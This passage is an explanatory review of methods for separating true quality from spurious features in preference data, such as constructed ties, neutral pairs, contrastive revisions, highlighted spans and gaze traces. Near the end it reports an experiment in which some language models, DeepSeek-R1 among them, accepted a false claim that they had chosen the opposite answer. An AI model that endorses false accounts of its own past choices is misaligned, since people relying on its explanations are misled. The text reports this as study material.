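The design also saves reading time. If the four outputs are about equally good, one ranking gives as much Fisher information about the effect of accuracy as 2.6 minimal pairs that differ in accuracy, and as much about the effect of length as 2.6 that differ in length. To provide the same information through separate pairs, annotators would have to read about ten outputs instead of four, and those pairs still might not reveal an interaction between accuracy and length.

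### Conjoint analysis

With more features, a complete set soon becomes too large to rank. Five features with two levels each give 32 versions of an answer, and eight give 256. Social scientists handle this with *conjoint analysis*, in which people choose between options described by several attributes, such as two job candidates who differ in education, experience and age. Each person usually makes several choices. As *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains, the task forces people to make trade-offs, which reveal how much they value each attribute.

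Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) showed how to interpret the results causally. If the researcher sets every attribute at random, options with different levels of one attribute are the same on average in all the others. The difference in how often people choose options with each level is then the *average marginal component effect*, the attribute's effect averaged over the others.

For the flu question, a developer could make 32 versions of the answer, one for each combination of two settings for accuracy, length, tone, use of lists and number of caveats, then show annotators random pairs. In 1,000 choices, about 500 pairs would differ in any given feature. From those, the developer could estimate the longer answer's win rate to within about 4 percentage points, and could estimate the effects of the other four features equally well from the same 1,000 choices.

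The average effect depends on which versions annotators see. With the scores in the two-by-two example, length adds nothing on average if half of the answers are accurate, but 0.8 points if 90% are. A developer should either make the mix resemble the outputs the model will produce, or report the effect separately for accurate and inaccurate answers.

Researchers have started to combine conjoint analysis with language models. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) presents an open-source platform on which the researcher chooses the attributes and their levels, and generative models produce the text and images that people compare. *Multi-dimensional Bias* tests whether language models can stand in for human participants. The platform's method would suit a study of what people value in chatbot answers, though neither paper sets out to measure this.

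A developer can change a candidate's age in a table of attributes without changing anything else, but rewriting a text often changes several features at once. The developer therefore has to check the finished texts, as Abraham and colleagues did with their edited reviews. Some combinations are also hard to write naturally, such as a complete answer in 20 words, and annotators may react to the awkwardness instead of the feature.

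### Constructed ties

These designs measure what annotators reward, but a developer who already considers a feature spurious can use similar pairs to train a model to ignore it. In a *constructed tie*, the two outputs are equally good and differ only in spurious features, such as the correct flu answer with and without emojis. The developer picks the winner at random, or includes the pair twice so that each output wins once, and then trains with the ordinary loss.

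If $m$ is the model's score for the version with emojis minus its score for the plain one, the average loss over the two labels is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\right]$$

and its slope is $\frac{1}{2}\tanh(m/2)$. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues use this result to explain why some ties do more than others.

| Gap between the scores | Predicted preference for the version with emojis | Average push to close the gap |
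|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 |

When the gap is 1, a win for the emojis pushes it wider with a strength of 0.27, and a loss pushes it narrower with a strength of 0.73. Each happens half the time, so the gap shrinks. If the gap is already zero, the two pushes cancel and the tie has no effect. A soft label of 0.5 gives the same average push.

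Balanced ties push a feature's weight towards zero whether the weight is positive or negative, whereas the correction that Bharadwaj and colleagues used can train a model to penalise the feature.

According to the theory in Moya and colleagues' original paper, the benefit depends on how many ties there are and how much the tied outputs differ in spurious features. If ties make up 30% of the data and their spurious differences are about as large as those in ordinary pairs, the weight on spurious features falls to at most 70% of its former size. If the average squared difference is five times as large as in ordinary pairs, the weight falls to at most 32%. Pairs that are nearly tied in quality have a similar effect.

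### Experiments with ties

On the hotel task described earlier, training on ties raised accuracy from 64% to 87% when the test reversed the correlation between irrelevant details and quality, without lowering accuracy on data like the training set. The post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* also reports that ties with little contrast in the irrelevant details raised accuracy to only 77%. Both sets of ties were the same size, so the extra data alone can't explain the difference.

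*Selective Tie Learning* describes a way to choose which ties to use when training on all of them is impractical. The researchers first train a model on ordinary comparisons, then select the ties where the model's scores for the two options differ most. They tested this on a harder version of the hotel task and on pairs of safe and unsafe chatbot responses. In the chatbot pairs, the safe response always counted as better, and the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis so that the safe response usually had more. To make a tie, they copied another hotel's irrelevant details into a profile or deleted the diamonds from a safe response.

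The table shows the accuracy of a small Llama model, trained with DPO on 5,000 ordinary comparisons plus ties, when the irrelevant details carried no information.

| Ties added | Hotels | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| 500 chosen at random | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest score gaps | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 84.0% |

When the correlation was reversed, accuracy on hotels rose from 30.5% without ties to 92.1% with 500 selected ties. On the other task, adding all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the number of diamonds helped identify the safe response there.

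Ties worked best when the researchers retrained the model from the start. When they instead continued training the biased model on hotels, using all 2,000 ties, accuracy under reversed correlations rose to 80%, compared with 95% when they retrained it. The continued model's scores for tied hotels also ended up further apart than before. A developer who finds a bias in a finished model may therefore have to repeat the preference training.

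The experiments measured which of two given texts the model scored higher, not what it wrote. They also used details that a program can swap without changing anything else. Changing the length of an answer while keeping its content equally useful is much harder, and Moya and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a way to construct ties systematically at scale.

### Neutral pairs

RRM (robust reward model) reuses outputs written for other prompts instead of rewriting answers. For the flu question, a poem and a recipe written for two other requests would form a *neutral* pair, which Liu and colleagues label a tie because neither answers the question. They also pair each answer to the flu question with the poem or the recipe, and count the answer as the winner. A long answer full of bold text that won on its own prompt loses when it is reused on others, so length and bold text predict the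 winner less well.

The developer doesn't have to name any spurious features. The researchers started with 700,000 preference pairs and generated many more, keeping only those on which an ordinary reward model's prediction was off by at least 20 percentage points. For a neutral pair, the model had to give one output at least a 70% chance of winning. The filter dropped ties to which the model gave close to even odds, and the gradient result suggests these would have had little effect.

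They then used each reward model to label data for DPO and compared the resulting language models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that can adjust win rates for length.

| Reward model | Length-adjusted win rate | Average answer length, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| RRM without neutral pairs | 51.7% | 1,722 |
| RRM with neutral pairs | 52.5% | 1,723 |

Nearly all the gain came from pairs in which a relevant answer beat an irrelevant one. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, the version without neutral pairs scored slightly higher overall (8.44 against 8.31). RRM also raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

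Neutral pairs are less precise than constructed ties because the two outputs differ in almost everything. One may be careless or dangerous when the other is not, but the label still marks them as equal. Training on many such pairs could weaken a model's preference for qualities that matter for every prompt. Moya and colleagues say this is why their theory does not cover neutral pairs, and they have not compared the two methods experimentally.

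### Revising an answer to create the winner

A developer can also write an improved version of an output and train on the pair, with the revision as the winner. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues proposed this in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) as a remedy for the credit assignment problem. The aim is to leave fewer irrelevant differences between the two outputs for training to learn from.

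The CLAIR method takes an answer from the model being trained, here Llama 3 8B, and has a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, make small changes to improve the answer's clarity, correctness and engagement. In one example, the original answer miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table, and the revision corrects the number.

The researchers built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. For three of them, the table shows how far training moved the model's score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The figures are percentage points, averaged over 18 checkpoints. The same paper introduces APO-zero as an alternative to DPO.

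| Source of the winning output | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises the model's answer | −1.7 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of the model's two answers | +0.6 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo writes its own answer | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |

The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winning text in both. Revising the model's own answer did far better than replacing it, which supports the idea that irrelevant differences do harm. The advantage of revising over picking a winner is less certain, because with DPO it disappeared on one version of the benchmark and reversed on the other. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points comes from the best single checkpoint with APO-zero, so it is optimistic.

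The revisions also changed more than the name suggests. On average, an original and its revision shared 43% of their distinct tokens, while two independent answers from the same model shared 39%. The revision of the restaurant answer, for example, added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. A revised pair therefore narrows down the possible reasons for a preference but doesn't isolate one feature.

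### When the preferred text also becomes less likely

Pairs of very similar outputs can cause a problem in DPO, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs' changes in log-probability. All three cases below give the same loss.

| Change in log-probability of the preferred output | Change in log-probability of the rejected output | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | 3 |
| 0 | −3 | 3 |
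| −4 | −7 | 3 |

In the last case, the preferred output has become about 55 times less likely. Razin and colleagues (2025) call this *likelihood displacement* and link it to pairs whose two outputs are very similar. In a minimal pair, the words before the edit are the same in both outputs, so their contributions cancel. The words after the edit are also the same but follow slightly different text, so DPO raises their probabilities in the preferred output and lowers them in the rejected one. Because the two contexts are nearly identical, lowering the probability of the rejected output can also lower that of the preferred output. The lost probability goes to other outputs, which may be worse than both.

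D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked these changes on held-out pairs. DPO at first behaved like APO-zero, which raises the probability of preferred outputs, and later like APO-down, a loss designed to lower the probability of both outputs. APO-zero treats each output separately:

$$L = -\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}) + \sigma(r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here $r$ is $\beta$ times the change in an output's log-probability since the start of training. The loss rewards a rise for the chosen output and a fall for the rejected one, so lowering both no longer counts as success. This loss is appropriate only if the chosen output is better than what the model already writes. In experiments, APO-down worked better for a strong model trained on weaker outputs.

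A separate reward model doesn't have this problem, because its scores are not probabilities and lowering both scores in a pair by the same amount changes nothing. So minimal pairs are safer for training a reward model than for training a language model directly with DPO.

### Deciding that a difference should not matter

Constructed ties depend on someone's judgement that two outputs are equally good. A reader of the researchers' post objected that developers can't observe true quality and can only check more carefully than the annotators did, and that a careful check may share some of the annotators' mistakes. The researchers agreed that ties can't take a model beyond the best available check, but argued that using them can reduce the model's reliance on what looks good at a glance.

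Small errors in calling two outputs a tie do little harm because the winner is random. According to the post, if a judge instead had to pick the better of two nearly equal outputs, even a slight liking for length would make the longer one win more often. Large errors do more harm. For example, if the longer version of an exercise tip also explains how often to exercise, calling the two versions equal trains the model to ignore useful advice.

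Another option discussed in the post is to build pairs in which the better output has less of a spurious feature, such as a short correct answer that beats a long wrong one. Each of these pairs reduces the weight on length more than a tie does, but this method works only for features the developer can name and measure. A varied set of ties can also reduce reliance on features nobody has thought of, provided the tied outputs happen to differ in them.

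Before training on ties, a developer can show annotators a sample of the tied pairs and ask them to choose the better output in each. With 400 choices on different pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a 60% win rate for the longer version would show that annotators don't see the outputs as equal. The developer must then decide whether the annotators noticed something useful or were just impressed by the length. An even split wouldn't prove that annotators see the outputs as equal, because half may want more detail and half less. The check should also cover each type of prompt separately, since a caveat that adds nothing to an arithmetic answer may be essential in an answer about medicine.

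## Asking annotators to mark what they responded to

A developer can show annotators ordinary outputs and ask why they chose as they did, instead of building outputs that differ in one feature. This takes little extra time when the outputs are long. Models trained on highlighted passages have beaten models trained on choices alone, but the experiments don't establish that better credit assignment was the cause. The reasons annotators give are also not always what drove their choices.

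| Method | What the developer records | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| A question for each feature | Which output is better on accuracy, on tone and so on | An extra loss term for each feature |
| A written explanation | A sentence or two about the choice | A language model turns it into a list of features, or uses it to rewrite the output |
| Highlighted passages | Passages the annotator liked or disliked, often with reasons | A reward for each sentence, or new training pairs made by rewriting |
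| Traces of reading | Where the eyes or the mouse went, and for how long | An extra input to a model that predicts the choice |

### A question for each feature

The developer could also ask an annotator who prefers output A on the flu question which output has the better length and which has the better tone. If the annotator prefers B's length, the developer has direct evidence that the annotator did not choose A for its length.

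Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested such questions on a task in which people choose mushrooms to pick. Each mushroom has a texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell, with three possible values for each. Its total score is the sum of its scores on the six features. If someone picks a green, pleasant-smelling mushroom over a red, stinky one, the choice doesn't reveal whether colour or smell decided it. The researchers therefore also ask which mushroom the person prefers on each feature, and train on both kinds of answer:

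$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{choice}} + w\sum_j -\log \sigma\big(r_j^{\text{preferred}} - r_j^{\text{other}}\big)$$

$L_{\text{choice}}$ is the standard pairwise loss, and $r_j$ is a mushroom's score on feature $j$. The weight $w$ sets how much the feature answers count, and 0.5 worked best.

These answers show which option someone preferred on each feature, but not whether that feature affected the choice. Someone can prefer one mushroom's shape and still choose entirely by smell.

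### Written explanations and what they leave out

Peng and colleagues also ask people to explain their choices in words, to find out which features mattered. They assume that people mention every relevant feature, so they treat any feature left out of an explanation as irrelevant.

This assumption lets them create new training pairs without new labels. Suppose someone prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy red one and mentions only the colour. They should also prefer a heavy green mushroom to a light red one, so the algorithm swaps the two weights and keeps the label. If the two mushrooms differ on $k$ unmentioned features, there are $2^k - 1$ such swaps. An explanation that names two of six features can turn one labelled pair into 16, including the original.

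Across those 16 pairs, the winner has each value of an unmentioned feature exactly half the time, so the feature no longer predicts the label. A developer could get the same balance by varying the features independently, but here the annotator's report determines which features are balanced. If weight did matter and the annotator forgot to mention it, the new pairs train the model to ignore it.

When simulated people answered every question correctly, combining feature questions with swaps produced accurate scores from fewer examples than using either alone, and bare comparisons did worst. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered, because most of what a bare comparison shows is then irrelevant.

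Peng and colleagues also used real explanations from an earlier flight-booking study. One person wrote, "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 used each explanation to list which of eight features mattered, and the method again beat comparisons alone.

In a final test, 36 people judged mushrooms, 12 for each type of question. The results resembled those from the simulation, but the researchers had told participants how to calculate a mushroom's tastiness. The test therefore shows that people can report a rule they have just been given, but it doesn't show that they know what drives their own preferences.

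The effort results are also uncertain. People who answered feature questions took longer and reported more frustration than people who only made choices, but people who answered the same questions and also wrote explanations showed no significant increase in either. With 12 people in each group, individual differences could easily explain this.

A program can swap the weights of two mushrooms described by lists of numbers, but it can't swap the tone of two written answers without rewriting them, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Annotators also often explain their choices between texts in terms too vague to convert into features, such as "more helpful". Specific explanations can still help to check other methods. In Community Alignment, for example, 60% of the written reasons matched a feature that an algorithm had found.

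### A reward for each sentence

Highlighting records where the annotator found something good or bad, as well as what it was. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used highlights to change how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Annotators read one answer to a question, along with source passages, and marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that was false or unsupported. They also noted missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these three categories.

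In their example, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer wrongly states that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there.

| Part of the answer | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claim about time | +0.3 | −0.5 | |
| Correct explanation | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

An ordinary reward model would return one number for the whole answer, such as −0.35, and the reinforcement learning algorithm would have to infer which sentence lowered the score. Here the algorithm receives the penalty at the end of the incorrect sentence.

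An experiment on toxic language gives the clearest evidence that placing rewards this way helps. Wu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity score to train two models. One received a single reward at the end of its text, and the other received a reward after each sentence based on how much that sentence had changed the score. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the methods differ in where they assign credit. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Both models were versions of GPT-2, a very old model, and their outputs were at most 48 tokens long. The scores came from a classifier, so the experiment doesn't account for mistakes people make when marking text.

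The question-answering experiment did use human marks. Annotators took about six minutes per question, whether they marked one answer or compared four. When people compared the resulting models on 200 questions, they preferred the one trained on marks 30.5% of the time and the one trained on comparisons 24.5% of the time, with ties on the rest. Chance could easily produce that gap. The model trained on marks had a clearer advantage in completeness, where people preferred it 19.5% of the time and the other model 9.5%.

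Separate reward models also let the developer decide how much each feature counts. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average answer length from about 110 to 75 and made answers less complete and less accurate. A single preference label already reflects however the annotators happened to weigh these features against each other.

### Rewriting the passages that annotators disliked

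*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (December 2025) uses annotators' highlights to create new outputs rather than rewards. The researchers took documents such as restaurant reviews and news articles, had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about them, and sampled two answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy". They then chose the better answer and explained why.

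Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer but only 0.5 liked ones. The same Llama model then read all the marks and reasons and rewrote the answer from start to finish, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each new version was paired with the one before it and labelled the winner for training. The researchers obtained 1,303 such pairs from 277 answers.

The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for a choice alone, and produced about ten training pairs instead of one.

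The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on several kinds of pairs. Four people then compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and an AI judge compared answers to 138. The table gives Elo ratings, in which only the differences matter.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo from people | Elo from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 1383 | 1355 |
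| Imitation of the full rewrites | | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary pairs, labelled by choice | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edit against original | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrite against original | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, random sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The 169-point gap between all the stepwise edits and the ordinary pairs means that people would prefer the stepwise model's answer about 73% of the time. The human ratings are imprecise because they come from only 263 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The AI judge's ratings showed a similar advantage with much less uncertainty.

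### Whether finer credit assignment explains the gain

A full rewrite differs from the original in about five places, while a stepwise edit targets one. If knowing exactly which change was the improvement helped the model learn, stepwise edits should do better than the same number of full rewrites. With human judges, stepwise edits scored 1620 and full rewrites 1612, a difference that predicts a 51% win rate, and the AI judge slightly preferred the full rewrites. Using all 1,303 stepwise pairs added only 14 points with human judges, so the extra pairs helped less than you would expect from their number.

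The gain over ordinary pairs may therefore come mainly from the winning text. The winner of an ordinary pair is only the better of two answers that the model already writes, whereas a rewrite can be better than both. This could also explain why the first edits scored about 95 points lower with people than the other stepwise edits, despite being just as narrow, since a later step's winner also contains all the earlier improvements. Another possible explanation is that the first edits are less varied, because they all fix the first passage that the annotator disliked.

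But imitating the full rewrites did not improve the model at all, so better text can't be the whole explanation. The model had to learn from the contrast between the rewrite and the original. That contrast may help with credit assignment, since a rewrite keeps much of the original answer, whereas two independent answers differ throughout. The experiment provides no sign that narrowing the contrast further, to one passage, helps.

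The comparison with ordinary pairs has other weaknesses. The models trained on rewritten pairs had first learned to imitate the rewrites, while the model trained on ordinary pairs had not. The training losses also differed because the researchers picked whichever worked best for each kind of data. DPO sometimes failed badly on the stepwise pairs, whose outputs are nearly identical.

A more important gap is that the researchers trained no model on rewrites made without the human marks, for example by simply asking Llama to improve its own answers. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the annotators' highlights contributed and how much came from giving the model a second attempt. The rewrites could also introduce new differences. In one published example, a short sentence about nacho toppings became two long ones, so the model may have learned partly to write more. It is also unknown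 whether this method would help a much stronger model.

### When annotators highlight different passages

Four annotators marked the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47), but hardly at all on the exact passages and reasons. The researchers argue that this doesn't mean the annotators contradicted each other, because they weren't asked to mark every fault. One person might highlight a vague claim and another a repeated one, and each might accept the other's mark.

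That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A developer could test this by showing annotators some passages that others had marked and some that nobody had, and asking whether each contains a fault. If annotators find faults in the marked passages far more often, the marks reflect shared judgements.

Requiring annotators to mark errors with identical boundaries also makes agreement look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues found little agreement on where an error began and ended, but reasonably high agreement on whether a sentence contained a factual error. They therefore trained the accuracy reward model on whole sentences.

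### What reading behaviour reveals

Recording how annotators read doesn't require asking them any extra questions. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurred except around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path approximated the path of the eyes.

In 54% of trials, annotators reread something, most often the answer they went on to choose. They also skipped more of the rejected answer than of the chosen one, especially towards the end. The content of a passage can't have affected the choice if the annotator never read it, but the usual training loss still assigns it credit or blame.

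Annotators who agreed were also more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. Those who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. These differences are small, and a difficult pair could cause both the hesitation and the disagreement. The study did not test whether reading behaviour can predict disagreement on new pairs or, since it used no eye tracker, what gaze data would add.

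Eye tracking has produced similarly modest results. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read pairs of answers in a laboratory. They spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The labels came from the original dataset, so "rejected" does not always mean the reader rejected the answer.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared gaze with mouse movements. They used webcams to record where online workers looked while comparing answers from two chatbots, and trained models to predict 695 choices. They then used the predicted choices as labels to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10.

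| Information used to predict the choice | Accuracy | Gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, with answer lengths | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, with answer lengths | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse, with answer lengths | 64.2% | 0.19 |

Adding gaze to the mouse data raised prediction accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but language models trained on the combined predictions improved less than those trained on predictions from mouse data alone. Chang and colleagues suggest that the combined model had fitted noise in the webcam gaze data. The mouse data were informative partly because people have to scroll through a long answer, which shows how far they read.

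The accuracies in the last three rows are probably too high because the researchers selected the 50 most useful measurements using all 695 comparisons, including the ones they later tested on. Without that selection, accuracy with gaze and mouse data together was 60.7%.

Predicted gaze is easier to obtain than recorded gaze. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) had one model estimate how long people would look at each word, then fed the estimates into a reward model along with the text. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 65.5% to as much as 71.5% on one dataset, and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another. The estimates come from the text alone, so they can't show what a particular annotator noticed. They may help a reward model learn from a few thousand pairs by marking the words that readers usually dwell on.

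None of these methods uses reading traces to assign credit to particular passages, and it's not obvious how one could. A long look shows that a passage got attention, but not whether it counted for or against the answer. In one trial recorded by de Langis and colleagues, an annotator read an answer about flavouring beef patties and lingered over its odd claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, but still chose that answer.

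### Whether people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one experiment, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. Instead, they described differences in the stockings.

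In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested something similar in preference labelling. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the choices, the next page labelled the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these cases. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but then praised the rejected answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

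So people can write a convincing reason for a choice they did not make. This doesn't prove that their reasons are wrong when they explain a real choice. Some justifications in the study referred to the answer the person had originally picked, so those people still had some memory of their reasons even though they reported nothing unusual. Participants also had to write with only one answer on the screen. Annotators who highlight passages before they choose, with both answers visible, have less to reconstruct from memory. But marking first could change the choice, since someone who has just highlighted five faults in one answer may feel obliged to pick the other.

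Explanations from AI annotators need checking too. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had chosen the opposite of their actual answer. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the reasoning was removed and only the choice remained, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%, which suggests that it had been checking the claim against its earlier text.

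Separate questions about each feature are subject to the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences judgements of individual qualities. An annotator who likes the flu answer because it is correct may also rate its tone and length as better. In the extreme case, the judgement of every feature matches the overall choice. The loss then rewards the tone and length of answers that were chosen for their accuracy, so the features remain confounded even though the data appear to separate them.

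### Checking reasons with randomised edits

A developer can measure the halo effect with minimal pairs, such as two versions of an answer that are identical except that one gives the wrong drug dose. If annotators must say which version has the better tone, they should split about evenly. If 70% choose the version with the correct dose, their judgement of accuracy has influenced their judgement of tone. Having different people judge accuracy and tone would reduce the problem, although each person may still form an overall impression.

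A developer can check highlighted passages in the same way. Suppose output A loses to output B 70% of the time, and annotators highlight a rambling sentence in A as the reason. The developer makes two edited versions of A, one without that sentence and one without an unmarked sentence of similar length, and randomly assigns each new annotator one version to compare with B. The original annotators should not do this comparison because they may try to be consistent with the reasons they gave.

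| Version of A | Share who prefer A to B if the stated reason is right | Share if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 30% |
| Without the highlighted sentence | 50% | 32% |
| Without an unmarked sentence | 32% | 32% |

With 200 comparisons of each edited version, spread over many outputs, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is about nine percentage points, which is small enough to detect the 18-point difference in the middle column. The result applies to annotators' marks on average and can't show whether one person's reason for one choice was correct.

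The edits can also reveal influences that annotators never mention. If deleting unmarked sentences raises A's win rate as much as deleting marked ones, people may prefer shorter answers. The developer should then treat length as a likely cause of the choices, even if no annotator ticked "too wordy".
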